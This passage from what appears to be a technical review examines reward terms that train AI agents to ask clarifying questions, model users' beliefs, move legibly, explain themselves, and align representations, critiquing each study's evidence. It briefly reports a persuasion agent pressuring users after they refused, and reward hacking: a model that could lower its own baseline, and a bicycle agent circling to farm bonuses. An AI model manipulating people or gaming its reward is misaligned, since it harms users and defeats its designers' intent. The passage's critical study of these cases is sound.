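Here y* is the correct answer and P_ref is the probability that a reference model gives it. If the user's reply raises this probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the gain is ln 3, or about 1.10. The program limits the gain to between −0.5 and 2.0 and multiplies it by 0.3, so this question would earn 0.33. Both versions of the conversation include the agent's question, so the gain measures only the effect of the reply, and the agent can't earn anything by hinting at the answer in its question.

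This term can't teach an agent to ask if the agent never tries. Li and colleagues first trained their models on about 1,300 example conversations, and afterwards the models still never asked. The other term is therefore a bonus for when to ask:

| | Agent asks | Agent answers at once |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear question | −0.3 | 0 |

If the agent thinks a question has probability q of being ambiguous, asking earns 0.3q − 0.3(1 − q) on average and answering at once earns −0.3q, so asking is better when q is above 1/3. If the agent also earned 0.3 for answering a clear question directly, this threshold would rise to 1/2, so leaving that reward out encourages asking. The threshold is a rough guide, because the agent also earns a score for its answer and the training method rescales rewards among attempts at the same question.

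Li and colleagues tested each part with a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,952 questions about financial reports. The answer score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how many words the model's answer shares with the correct one.

| Terms added to the answer score | Answer score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| Information gain only | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
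| Bonus only | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Neither | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

The bottom row uses task reward alone, so this comparison is cleaner than CoSIR's. The agent already had a reason to ask, because a wrong guess lowered its answer score, but it had rarely discovered this by the end of training. The added terms raised the task score itself, so here they helped the agent learn. The bonus had the most influence on how often the agent asked. Information gain appears to have made the questions more useful, since with the bonus alone the agent asked often but its answers were worse than with both terms.

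With the full method, the model also often asked for clarification unnecessarily. About 16 per cent of the questions in this dataset are ambiguous. If the test questions have the same mix, roughly three in five of the conversations in which the model asked for clarification began with a clear question. With the same method, Gemma-2-9B did this much less often, asking for clarification on 81.3 per cent of ambiguous questions and only 3.1 per cent of clear ones.

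The size of the effect is uncertain because Li and colleagues trained each version only once. When they changed the bonus from 0.3 to 0.1 or 0.5, the answer score fell to about 0.70, below the 0.736 they got with no bonus. Either 0.3 is an unusually good value, or chance differences between training runs are nearly as large as the effects in the table. The method helped on two other sets of questions. After separate training on each, the 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 0.638 to 0.724 on questions about text passages, and its share of exactly right answers rose from 10.9 to 51.1 per cent on general-knowledge questions. Both comparisons are with the model that was trained only on the example conversations and never asked questions, so they do not isolate the effect of the two terms.

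The results also depend on the simulated user. GPT-4o played the user and was instructed to reveal only the detail the agent asked for and to push back on vague questions. When a 3-billion-parameter model replaced it, the answer score fell to 0.677, about the same as with no added reward terms. Li and colleagues checked eight of the small model's replies and found that only one matched what the user was supposed to want. When asked which period the user meant, for example, the model gave the 2019 financial year instead of the change from the first quarter to the second.

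### Who should score the question

CIGAsk scores questions with a reference model that stays fixed throughout training. When Li and colleagues had the model being trained score its own questions instead, the answer score fell from 0.795 to 0.607, and the model asked about only 23.3 per cent of ambiguous questions. They attribute this to the reward shifting as the model changes.

Three months earlier, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, had let a model score its own questions without such a collapse. They trained a small model, the clarifier, to help a separate agent that handles shop orders and airline bookings. After the agent uses a tool, the clarifier can put a question to a simulated user. Its reward is:

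R = (1/L) [log P(goal | conversation, question, reply) − log P(goal | conversation)]

The goal is a written description of what the user wants, and L is its length in tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. Dividing by L keeps longer goals from producing larger rewards.

A model that scores itself could raise R by getting worse at predicting the goal without help, because R measures how much help improves its prediction. Deng and colleagues tracked the unaided prediction and saw only mild fluctuations. Their result may differ from CIGAsk's because their clarifier only asks questions and leaves the task to a fixed agent, while CIGAsk trains one model to do both.

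The clarifier also needs no labels for ambiguity. If it asks nothing, the two probabilities are equal and it earns 0. A useful question earns a positive reward, and a distracting exchange can earn a negative one. The difference from CIGAsk makes sense because CIGAsk's model never asked questions at first and had to be trained to ask, while the clarifier had to be trained to ask less. Its average fell from 4.2 questions per task before training to 1.3 after.

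The trained clarifier improved task success only modestly. With a Qwen3-8B agent, average success on the shop and airline tasks rose from 15.4 per cent without a clarifier to 17.8 per cent with the trained one. Across five agents, Deng and colleagues report an average gain of 3.7 points, although their figures for the individual agents average 3.4. Even when the Qwen3-8B agent had the user's full goal from the start, it succeeded only 18 per cent of the time, so missing information was not the main obstacle in these tasks.

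One of their tests is hard to interpret. When they rewarded only the probability after the exchange, without subtracting the probability before it, success fell five points to 12.8 per cent. But their training method measures each question's reward against the average for several questions asked at the same point in a conversation. The probability before the exchange is the same for all of these questions, so leaving it out should not change what the model learns. The drop must come from some other difference between the versions or from variation between runs.

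### Rewards for knowing what the partner believes

A good question can establish what a person means, but the person may be mistaken. In *BASIS*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 100 real conversations between programmers and coding agents, each longer than eight turns. In 47 of them, the programmer's instructions were incomplete, incorrect or both. The agent followed these instructions literally in 22 cases, asked for clarification but accepted the programmer's mistaken view of the problem in 16, and recognised what was wrong and acted on it in only nine.

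In a typical mistake, a user sees an error message about a missing software package and asks the agent to reinstall it. The package is already installed, but the program is running in the wrong environment. If the agent asks which version to install, the question is clear and relevant but won't help fix the error.

Ruan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to write down what the user believes and what kind of user they are before proposing a solution. The reward combines four scores:

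R = 0.1 × format + 0.25 × belief + 0.25 × user profile + 0.4 × solution

With these weights, an agent earns 0.6 for a perfect account of the user with a useless solution, and 0.5 for the reverse. The designer therefore rewards understanding the user slightly more than solving the problem.

On test conversations with ten earlier turns, the average solution score rose from 31.6 to 41.1 out of 100, and the belief score rose from 34.5 to 45.4. The solution score also rose by 9 points on problems about cultural knowledge, a subject not in the training data. But Ruan and colleagues compared the model only with its untrained version, not with one trained on solutions alone, so the belief reward may have contributed little to these gains.

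Ruan and colleagues have better evidence that information about beliefs is useful. Giving models the user's actual belief and profile generally led to better solutions, while giving them another user's belief and profile made solutions worse on average. Still, a model can identify a user's belief without questioning it. In one case, a developer thought that a database tool was looking for certificate files in the wrong folder. Both the untrained and the trained model recognised this belief, but the untrained model adopted it and proposed new file paths. The trained model worked out that the certificate settings were not reaching the tool. The researchers chose this example because the contrast was clear, so it doesn't show how often training has this effect.

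An accurate picture of someone's beliefs can also serve to change them. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Training Against Soft Users*, trained agents for persuasion, emotional support and negotiation. Their method, mentalized self-play, describes a simulated user's beliefs, desires and intentions in words, and adds numbers for receptivity, confidence and mood. The agent's reward at each turn is:

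R = progress towards a target state − 0.25 × (squared error in the estimate of the user's current state)

In the persuasion task, the goal is for the user to trust a charity and intend to donate now. The method also trains the simulated user, rewarding it for resisting persuasion and for behaving rationally. This is meant to keep the agent from succeeding just because the user gives in too easily.

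The estimation term depends on a separate model, which estimates the user's state from the conversation and gives the agent this estimate. The agent can therefore increase this reward only by steering the conversation so that later estimates are more accurate, for example by drawing out what the user thinks. That is useful to reward, but it differs from rewarding the agent for its own inferences.

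A 4-billion-parameter agent obtained a donation in 78.8 per cent of conversations with users trained to resist, compared with 57.6 per cent for an agent trained only to imitate human dialogues. Liu and colleagues never removed the estimation term by itself, so its contribution is unknown. The main term rewards agreement with a conclusion the designer chose in advance. In 10 of the 21 conversations where the agent failed, it had repeatedly pressured the user, sometimes after the user had clearly refused for financial reasons. A designer who wants shared understanding would need a target that depends on the facts, so that the agent also earns reward when a well-informed user says no.

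### What the training program has to know

All five methods depend on information that a real collaborator would not have:

| Method | What training requires | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| CoSIR | The complete table and its best option | Copies of the same model |
| CIGAsk | The correct answer, the user's intended question and a label for ambiguity | GPT-4o as the user |
| Deng and colleagues' clarifier | The user's full goal | A simulated user that answers only specific questions |
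| BASIS | The user's belief and background, and the real problem | Invented users in written conversations |
| Mentalized self-play | A label for the user's state and a target state | A simulated user trained to resist |

The bookcase robot's designer knows what the bracket is for and could list the facts Ana needs, but it is harder to find out what Ana believes. CoSIR infers what each agent should believe from the messages it received. In BASIS, a language model generates the user's beliefs and then writes a conversation to match. Mentalized self-play relies on labels from GPT-4o. People who checked 160 of these labels rated the descriptions of beliefs, desires and intentions at about 4.6 out of 5 for consistency with the dialogue. Even an accurate reading of a dialogue can miss a belief that the person never revealed.

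Li and colleagues suggest replacing the ambiguity labels with an estimate based on how much a model's answers to a question vary, but CIGAsk would still need the correct answer. Another approach is to train agents on tasks where the truth is known and hope that their habits carry over to other tasks. CoSIR's results on seven new tasks are the best evidence that they do, though all the teammates in those discussions were language models.

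None of the five studies tested its trained agents with people, which is the most important step for a designer who wants Ana to understand the bracket. If the robot told her that the bracket fixes the bookcase to the wall, a CoSIR-style evaluator would give the robot full credit as soon as the message arrived, even if Ana thought the bracket was there to keep the bookcase straight.

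## Rewarding behaviour that a person can follow, and matched internal models

Even if Ana knows everything about the bookcase, she may not be able to tell whether the robot is going for the back panel or the shelves when it sets off across the room, so she can't help with either. A designer can reward the robot for moving in a way that makes its goal clear to her.

### Movements that reveal a goal

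Legibility is how easily an observer can infer an agent's goal or plan from its behaviour. Researchers usually measure it as the probability an observer assigns to the agent's true goal after seeing part of what it does. *Teammates, Am I Clear?* (Faria, Melo and Paiva, 2025) gives an example from furniture assembly. If an agent collects every piece of a cabinet's frame before it starts building, its partner can see that it is working on the frame and start on the drawers. If the agent instead fetches each piece as it needs it, the partner takes longer to work out what it is building.

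Sometimes the clearest behaviour takes longer. Suppose the back panel and the stack of shelves are each too heavy for Ana or the robot to lift alone, and the robot's next job is to move the panel. The direct route to the panel takes 6 steps, and the first 4 are also on the direct route to the shelves. Another route, round the table, takes 8 steps, but its first step already leads away from the shelves. Ana is 6 steps from both the panel and the shelves, and starts walking once she knows where the robot is going.

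| | Direct route | Round the table |
|---|---|---|
| Ana knows the goal | after step 5 | after step 1 |
| Robot arrives | step 6 | step 8 |
| Ana arrives | step 11 | step 7 |
| They can lift the panel | step 11 | step 8 |

The robot walks two steps further, and the pair can lift the panel three steps sooner.

Faria and colleagues use a reward from their earlier work on "policy-legible" decision processes. It scores each action by the probability that an observer who saw only that action would give to the true goal. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Active Legibility in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, write it out in full:

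r_leg(s, a) = exp(βQₙ(s, a)) / Σₘ exp(βQₘ(s, a))

Here n is the true goal, and the sum covers every possible goal m. Qₘ(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then pursues goal m as well as it can. A higher β means the observer expects the agent to be more efficient.

Suppose the robot loses 1 point for each step and the shelves are also 6 steps away by the direct route. The first step on that route has a Q of −6 for both goals, so its legible reward is 0.5. The first step round the table has a Q of −8 for the panel and, say, −12 for the shelves. With β = 1, its legible reward is 1 / (1 + e⁻⁴), or about 0.98.

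To compute this reward, the designer needs a list of possible goals and a good policy for each one. The formula has no separate reward for completing the task, and Liu and colleagues point out that it is hard to guarantee that an agent trained this way will do so.

The robot could learn to go round the table from task reward alone if its training partner responded to the clearer route. If the robot could move the panel alone, the detour would only add two steps.

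### Legible leaders in teams of agents

Faria and colleagues tested the legible reward in teams of two agents, a leader and a follower. They first trained both agents on task reward, then fixed the follower's policy and trained the leader on the legible reward. In the first game, the pair had to collect six pieces of food from a grid in an order that only the leader knew. Neither agent could pick up food alone, so the follower had to infer each target from the leader's movements.

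The researchers ran about 250 games with each kind of leader on each of seven grid sizes. Teams with a legible leader finished significantly sooner on five of them. On the other two, they averaged one step fewer (38 instead of 39, and 54 instead of 55). On the three largest grids, the follower identified each target about 8 to 17 steps sooner.

In a second game, the pair had to catch seven prey that ran away from them. On a 10×10 grid, a legible leader cut the average time from about 113 steps to 90. On a 15×15 grid, the follower still identified the next target sooner with a legible leader, but the team took about 135 steps whether or not the leader was legible. Faria and colleagues suggest that a leader that heads straight for its prey gives the other prey less chance to cluster, which makes up for the follower's slower start.

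The follower inferred goals with Bayes' rule, much as the legible reward assumes an observer will. People may interpret the same movements differently.

Liu, Pan and colleagues keep the task reward and add a bonus for each action that brings the follower's beliefs closer to the truth:

r′ = r + λ(D_before − D_after)

D is the divergence between the follower's beliefs about the leader's goal and the true goal. Rewarding the change in D rather than its level removes an incentive to waste time. If the leader earned a bonus for every step on which its goal was clear, it could collect more by walking back and forth in a place that revealed the goal. With this formula, it earns no net bonus from a loop that leaves the follower's beliefs where they started.

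The size of the bonus is harder to interpret. The paper's divergence, as written, is infinite whenever the follower has any doubt, because it divides by the zero probability of each wrong goal. A working program has to replace those zeros with small numbers, and the size of the bonus depends on the numbers chosen.

The researchers tested the method in a maze with four exits, where only the leader knew which exit both agents had to reach. Without the bonus, the follower predicted the exit correctly in fewer than 70 per cent of episodes and needed nearly half the journey to do so. As the weight of the bonus increased, the follower's accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent and the time it needed almost halved. The task score, however, was highest at a weight of 0.01 and fell sharply at 0.1, probably because the leader put too much effort into showing its goal.

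At the better weight, the pair scored 0.89, compared with 0.54 for the best of five standard methods. Those methods did not include the follower's goal prediction, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the bonus. In a separate comparison that used another learning algorithm and kept the prediction in both conditions, adding the bonus raised success from 15 to 20 per cent.

### Adding legibility after training

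A designer can also make an agent more legible without training it again. Persiani and Hellström (2022), in *Policy Regularization for Legible Behavior*, start with a set of finished policies and adjust the value of each action:

Q_leg(s, a) = Q(s, a) + λ log P(true policy | s, a)

P is the probability that an observer would assign to the agent's actual policy after seeing the action. The logarithm is 0 if the action could come only from that policy and becomes more negative as the action fits other policies better. The agent therefore passes over a good action only when it is ambiguous and a clearer one is nearly as good.

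In the main test, an agent moved through tunnels that contained obstacles and patches of four colours. It earned points on patches of its own colour and crashed if it hit an obstacle. The observer had to work out which colour the agent was collecting.

| Weight | Average probability given to the true policy | Share of available reward collected | Tunnels completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 99% |
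| 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 95% |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 95% |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 87% |

With four colours, an observer who guessed would give the true policy a probability of 0.25, so the original agent was hardly legible. The adjusted agent avoided patches of other colours, although no rule required this. Persiani and Hellström conclude that the agent performs noticeably worse only at high weights. That is fair for the reward it collected, but even the smallest weight raised the share of tunnels in which it crashed from 1 to 5 per cent.

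The observer in this test was a copy of the agent's own network, so it had an exact model of how an agent collecting each colour would behave. No people took part. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, a 2021 workshop paper by the same researchers, posted online in 2026, reports a similar trade-off between legibility and efficiency in planning. It also reports that some kinds of task leave less room than others to make a plan clearer.

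### Showing people what the robot believes

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, tested legible movement with people. Their system is for robot arms that help users with motor impairments pick up objects. The user steers with a joystick while the robot infers which object they want and helps move the arm towards it. If a tissue and a cup lie in roughly the same direction, the shortest path to the tissue doesn't show which object the robot has inferred. The user may then keep steering when the robot has already inferred the right object, or notice too late that it has inferred the wrong one.

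At each moment, the robot chooses the movement a that maximises:

λ[log P(a | inferred object) − log P(a | most likely alternative)] + closeness to the inferred object

P comes from a model of how people steer towards each object. The part in brackets is 0 if a movement is equally likely for the tissue and the cup, and ln 4, or about 1.39, if it is four times as likely for the tissue. The robot also takes more control from the user when it is confident and close to the object.

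In the food game, the leader's movements revealed its own goal, whereas this robot's movements reveal its belief about the user's goal, which the user can correct if it is wrong. Twenty people used the system in a simulation and 15 used it with a real arm. Compared with ordinary assistance, legible assistance significantly improved their understanding of what the robot believed and reduced the effort they spent on steering. Because the robot calculates its movements as it goes and does not learn them through reinforcement learning, the study is evidence that legibility helps people, but not that a particular training method will produce it.

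### Explaining what the person has missed

The robot's movements can show Ana that it is about to fix the bracket to the wall, but not why. To explain why, the robot has to work out what she doesn't know and tell her. *Explanation-based Reward Coaching to Improve Human Performance via Reinforcement Learning* (Tabrez, Agrawal and Hayes, 2019) introduced RARE, a method that does this by treating a person's poor move as a sign that they don't know part of the reward.

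In the simplest example, a grid has a reward of 10 in the top left corner and 100 in the top right. Someone who heads for the top left probably doesn't know about the 100. The robot has a model of the person for every combination of known and unknown rewards, and compares how well each model predicts the person's moves. Suppose someone who knows about both rewards would turn left 10 per cent of the time, and someone who knows only about the 10 would do so 90 per cent of the time. If these two cases start out equally likely, one left turn raises the probability that the person doesn't know about the 100 from 50 to 90 per cent.

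Speaking is one of the actions the robot can choose. To decide what to say, it simulates the outcome of the person's current plan. It then repeats the simulation with each missing part of the reward added in turn, and picks the part that would most improve the outcome. The explanation follows a template that gives the action, the failure it will lead to and the reason.

RARE's reward contains no measure of understanding. The robot speaks when a better-informed partner would earn enough extra task reward to justify the interruption.

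Tabrez and colleagues tested the method with 26 people, who each worked with a robot arm to fill a six-by-six grid with coloured blocks. No row could repeat a colour, and no block could touch another of the same colour. The robot knew all the solutions. If a person picked up a block that would make the puzzle impossible to solve, the robot warned them before they put it down. Ten people heard only that the move would cause the game to fail, and ten also heard which rule they would eventually break. The other six made no such mistakes.

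The game ended early for eight of the ten people who heard only the warning, but for two of the ten who also heard the reason. A standard test for small counts gives a p-value of about 0.02, although the researchers had not expected this difference or planned to test it. People who ignored the bare warning often said they didn't trust it. One complained that the robot "was not giving me the reasons why the move was wrong". People also rated the robot that gave reasons as more helpful than the one that only gave warnings, but not as significantly more intelligent.

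These results are good evidence that reasons make people more likely to act on a correction, but weaker evidence that RARE repaired anyone's idea of the reward. All the participants had learned the two rules and solved practice puzzles beforehand, so most of their mistakes probably came from not looking far enough ahead. One participant said the robot had taught them to think about later moves, which supports this reading.

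The main outcomes were also ratings. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sanneman and Shah, 2021) proposes more direct tests, such as having people pick the parts of the reward from a list or demonstrate the best behaviour.

RARE has two limits that would matter outside a puzzle. The number of models doubles with each part of the reward, so a task whose reward has ten parts needs 1,024 models. The models also cover only rewards that a person has missed. If Ana imagined an extra reward, for example because she thought that every joint needed glue, the robot would have no model of her mistake.

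### Explanations that improve what people teach back

RARE assumes that the robot knows the true reward, but often only the person knows what matters. *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) studied a game in which each side had something to learn from the other. A person commanded three robot scouts that had to cross an unknown map of 20 by 20 squares. The scouts had four possible goals: saving time, investigating bombs, exploring the map and collecting resources. Only the person knew how much each goal counted, so the scouts had to find out.

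In each round, every scout proposed a route, and the person accepted or rejected it. The scouts assumed that people tend to accept routes that serve the goals they value. They also assumed that people try to teach, so the answers someone gave were probably more useful than the alternatives. The scouts always proposed the routes that looked best under their current estimate, even if another proposal would have taught them more. This let the person see the scouts' current estimate.

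The analysis covered 135 students in three groups of 45. One group saw only the proposed routes. Another also saw a brief reason, such as that a route would save time. The third saw a full explanation of what the scout would gain and give up, and how its estimate of the person's values was changing. The scouts learned the same way in all three groups.

Yuan and colleagues measured agreement by comparing how each side ranked the four goals. Their measure, Kendall's τ, is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.5 means the two rankings put 75 per cent of the pairs of goals in the same order.

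| Group | Scouts' estimate against the person's true values | Person's estimate of the scouts' values | Average playing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals only | 0.2 | No improvement during the game | 20.8 minutes |
| Brief explanation | 0.4 | Improved | 22.5 minutes |
| Full explanation | 0.5 | Improved most | 32.3 minutes |

The first column of results is more surprising, because the scouts learned more about the person even though the explanations went from the scouts to the person. Yuan and colleagues think people gave more useful answers once they could see what the scouts had got wrong. Explanations can therefore improve the agent's understanding as well as the person's, which gives a designer a reason to reward them even when only the agent needs to learn.

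People who received full explanations played about as many rounds as the others but took roughly 50% longer than those who saw only proposals. They understood the scouts better than people who received brief explanations did, but the scouts did not learn significantly more from them. People may not have been able to use the extra detail because each round had only eight possible combinations of answers.

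The three groups did not differ in how much they trusted the scouts. The scouts always reached the destination eventually, so people had little reason to lose trust in them. The researchers left the effect on task performance for later work, so the study does not show whether the better-informed teams played better.

### Training an agent and a simulated person to match

Li and Song (2025), in *Co-Alignment*, try to build shared understanding into both partners' internal representations, the lists of numbers their networks compute from what they observe. Their method, Bidirectional Cognitive Alignment (BiCA), trains an agent and a simulated person at the same time. It also trains a generator that invents a code for the agent's messages, a mapper that translates the simulated person's representation into the agent's, and an instructor that can step in to guide the simulated person.

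Training tries to minimise a loss with six parts:

L = L_task + λ_A[KL_A − τ_A]₊ + λ_H[KL_H − τ_H]₊ + βL_IB + μL_rep + κL_teach

| Part | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| L_task | Poor results on the task, for both the agent and the simulated person |
| [KL_A − τ_A]₊ | Movement of the agent's policy beyond a set distance from a reference policy |
| [KL_H − τ_H]₊ | The same for the simulated person |
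| L_IB | The amount of information in the agent's messages, to keep the code simple |
| L_rep | A mismatch between the two partners' representations |
| L_teach | Each time the instructor steps in |

The brackets with a plus sign equal zero until a policy has moved further than its budget τ. The program adjusts λ_A and λ_H automatically, as in other constrained training, and the designer sets the other three weights.

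L_rep is the part that is supposed to bring the two partners' ideas of the task together:

L_rep = W₂²(z_H, T(z_H)) + (1 − ρ(z_H, z_A))

z_H is the simulated person's representation, z_A is the agent's, and T is the mapper. W₂ measures how far one cloud of points would have to move to become another. The correlation ρ is 1 when a weighted sum of one partner's numbers perfectly predicts a weighted sum of the other's.

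As printed, the first half of this formula compares the simulated person's representation with a translated copy of itself, so a mapper that changed nothing would score perfectly on that half. Only the correlation compares the simulated person with the agent.

Li and Song tested BiCA on an eight-by-eight grid with obstacles. The agent saw only the three-by-three area around it, while the simulated person saw the whole map and could send short hints, such as a direction or a number. The task reward was 50 points for reaching the goal, minus 1 for each step, 5 for each collision and 0.05 for each word of a message. An agent that arrived in 20 steps without collisions would earn about 30 points before deductions for messages, while one that wandered for the full 80 steps would lose at least 80. Task reward alone therefore gives both partners a strong reason to communicate.

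BiCA reached the goal in 85.5 per cent of episodes, compared with 70.3 per cent for the baseline, and took an average of 53.8 steps instead of 59.7.

### Why the headline result does not isolate shared understanding

The baseline lacked the learned code, the mapper and the instructor, and its simulated person did not adapt. Any of these differences could explain the extra 15 points. Adaptation is an especially simple explanation, since a team should do better if training improves both members. A training program can rewrite a simulated person's policy but not Ana's, and whether an agent should try to change her at all is a separate question.

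BiCA also scored higher on Li and Song's composite measure, the Bidirectional Alignment Score, at 68.9 per cent compared with 56.5. The score averages five quantities:

- how well models of the two partners predict their behaviour
- how much success changes after a small change to the message code
- how well the two representations match
- success and safety in unfamiliar conditions
- savings in steps and messages

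The first quantity, the match between representations, comes closest to measuring shared understanding. But BiCA trains for this match directly, so a high value shows that training worked as intended, not that the partners understood each other. Two of the other quantities partly measure task performance again. The formula for savings applies at a success rate of at least 90 per cent, which neither method reached on average.

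The choice of baseline made some of the largest reported gains almost inevitable. BiCA scored 91.2 per cent for "teaching effectiveness" and the baseline scored 45.3 per cent, but the baseline had no instructor. For "protocol convergence", BiCA scored 84.3 per cent and the baseline, which could not learn a protocol, scored 19.5 per cent.

An ablation, in which researchers change or remove one part of a method at a time, should show which parts matter. Li and Song report 15 of them. These are the ones that bear most directly on the loss:

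| Change to BiCA | Success | Alignment score |
|---|---|---|
| Representation term removed | 3.1% | 0.500 |
| Representation term raised | 6.3% | 0.500 |
| Instructor penalty removed | 15.6% | 0.500 |
| Instructor penalty raised | 12.5% | 0.500 |
| Tighter budgets | 6.3% | 0.303 |
| Looser budgets | 15.6% | 0.323 |

The drop from 85.5 to 3.1 per cent is weak evidence that the representation term is essential, because all 15 versions succeeded less than 16 per cent of the time, including those that only changed the size of a network. The baseline, which had no mapper, instructor or learned code, succeeded 70.3 per cent of the time. Removing one part can hardly do so much more damage than removing it along with several others, so the ablations must have differed from the main experiment in some way that the paper does not explain, such as much shorter training. The table also has no row for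 the complete method under the same conditions.

The success rates don't fit the paper's description of 500 test episodes for each version. No whole number of successes in 500 gives 3.13 or 6.25 per cent, the more exact figures in the table. All 15 rates are multiples of 1/32. If each version played 32 episodes, the team succeeded once without the representation term and twice with a stronger one, and a difference of one success is far too small to show an effect.

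The alignment scores don't help either. They are exactly 0.500 in all four versions that changed the representation term or the instructor penalty, as are the scores on a second composite measure, so 0.500 seems more likely to be a default value than a measured result.

Li and Song also trained partners to explore a space of simple images together, and report a correlation of 0.68 between the partners' representations. They did not compare their method with another on that task. They acknowledge that they used simulated people throughout and that the longest interactions in the navigation task lasted 80 steps.

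A fair test would first reproduce the full method's success rate of about 85 per cent, then measure the rate with only μ set to zero. Until someone runs this test, BiCA is evidence that training both partners with several extra components can beat a simpler system, but not that matching their representations helped.

### What a match between representations can leave out

Even if that test succeeded, similar representations would not necessarily mean shared understanding. Suppose each partner's representation were just a count of the steps since the episode began. The two counts would correlate perfectly but contain no information about where the goal was. The correlation would also be perfect if both partners had the same wrong idea of the map.

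Partners can also understand each other even when they represent things very differently. Ana thinks about the bookcase in words and pictures, while the robot computes with lists of numbers. The training program can't read Ana's thoughts as a list of numbers, so it could only match the robot's internal model to a simulated person's.

Each kind of training would teach the robot something different about the bracket. With a reward for legibility, it might carry the bracket to the wall early, letting Ana see what it was about to do but not necessarily why. With RARE, it could tell her that the bookcase might fall without the bracket, if her actions had revealed that she didn't know this and the accident affected the task reward. With a reward for matched representations, it might learn to represent the bracket as its simulated partner does, even if that partner mistakes it for a spare part.

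## Choosing how much the added term counts

After choosing how to reward the robot for helping Ana understand the bracket, a designer has to decide how much that reward should count relative to the reward for finishing the bookcase. The right weight depends on what the designer wants the added reward to do.

An added term that is only a learning aid should speed up the search for the best task policy without changing which policy is best. If the designer values shared understanding for its own sake and wants the term to change the goal, its weight has to be large enough to make a different policy best, and the robot will lose some task return.

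A designer can change the goal by accident. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), describe a simulated bicycle from 1998. Its trainers rewarded it for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles. In a simplified version, the rider loses 1 point per step, earns an extra 3 for each step towards the goal, and earns 100 for arriving. One step forward and one step back together earn 2 − 1 = 1 point, so a rider who goes back and forth for long enough earns more than one who arrives. Similarly, a robot that earned a fixed bonus for every explanation could keep explaining the bracket to collect more bonuses.

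### Added rewards that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of added reward that avoids this problem. In potential-based reward shaping, the designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might reflect how close the agent is to its goal. When the agent moves from s to s′, it earns the task reward plus:

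F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode of three steps, the added rewards come to:

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀

The potentials of the states in between cancel, however many steps there are. If the designer sets the final potential to 0, only −Φ₀ remains. The agent can't affect the state it starts in, so the returns of all policies shift by the same amount and their ranking doesn't change. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the whole reward, no other added reward for moving between states can guarantee this without further assumptions about the task.

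The guarantee holds at any weight, because λΦ is also a potential, but the weight can affect how quickly the agent learns. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several standard algorithms, adding these rewards has the same effect as changing the initial estimates of how good each action is. A large weight on a misleading potential therefore starts the agent with bad estimates that it must correct. Klassen points out that an ideal potential would equal the return an agent can expect from each state if it acts optimally. So if the added term is meant to help the agent learn, understanding should count for roughly as much as it adds to later task return.

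What Ana understands depends on the whole conversation as well as on where the boards are now. According to *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the guarantee still holds when the potential depends on the history of states. The potential can also change during training. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, explains that each reward must then use the old potential for the state the agent leaves and the new one for the state it reaches.

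### A bonus for asking about the shelf

In the earlier example, the robot earned 10 points for putting a shelf at the height Ana wanted and paid 1 point to ask her. At odds of 95/5, it averaged 9.5 by acting at once and 9 by asking. The average information in her answer is:

−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.286 bits

If the designer adds a bonus of λ points per bit, asking earns 9 + 0.286λ. This exceeds 9.5 once λ is above 0.5 / 0.286, or about 1.75. The robot then asks every time, and its average task return falls from 9.5 to 9.

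The potential-based version has a different effect. If the potential is −λ times the robot's uncertainty in bits, with no discounting, it starts at −0.286λ. If the robot asks, its uncertainty falls to 0 and it earns 0.286λ, and fixing the shelf adds nothing more. If it acts at once, the episode ends and the designer has to set the final potential to 0, so the robot also earns 0 − (−0.286λ) = 0.286λ.

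| Average reward at λ = 2 | Act at once | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | 9.50 | 9.00 |
| With a bonus per bit | 9.50 | 9.57 |
| With the potential-based reward | 10.07 | 9.57 |

With the potential-based reward, acting at once stays half a point ahead at every λ, because the robot gets the same added reward whether or not it learns what Ana wants. This kind of reward can help an algorithm discover questions that are already worth asking, but it can't make understanding valuable for its own sake.

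The result depends on the final potential. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each step normally subtracts the potential added by the previous step, but no later step can subtract the final potential. If the designer left the final potential at −0.286λ when the robot acted without asking, the robot would earn no added reward, and the threshold would again be 1.75. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) argues that a designer may sometimes want to give up the guarantee in this way because doing so can speed up learning.

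A designer can also use an ordinary bonus to help the agent learn and reduce it to zero by the end of training, as *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes. In the shelf example, the robot would ask while λ was above 1.75. Once λ fell below that, the robot should go back to acting without asking, if training continued for long enough.

### When half a point is worth losing

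Over 100 shelves, the robot loses 100 points by asking every time and avoids about five mistakes, so it gives up 20 points for each mistake avoided. The task reward deducts only 10 points per mistake, so asking every time is worthwhile if a shelf at the wrong height does more than twice the harm this penalty represents. A designer who knows that it does should correct the task reward instead of adding a bonus per bit, because the bonus also rewards information that doesn't matter. At λ = 2, the robot would gain by asking whether Ana prefers red or blue, if both were equally likely, because it would earn 2 points for the bit and lose 1 for asking.

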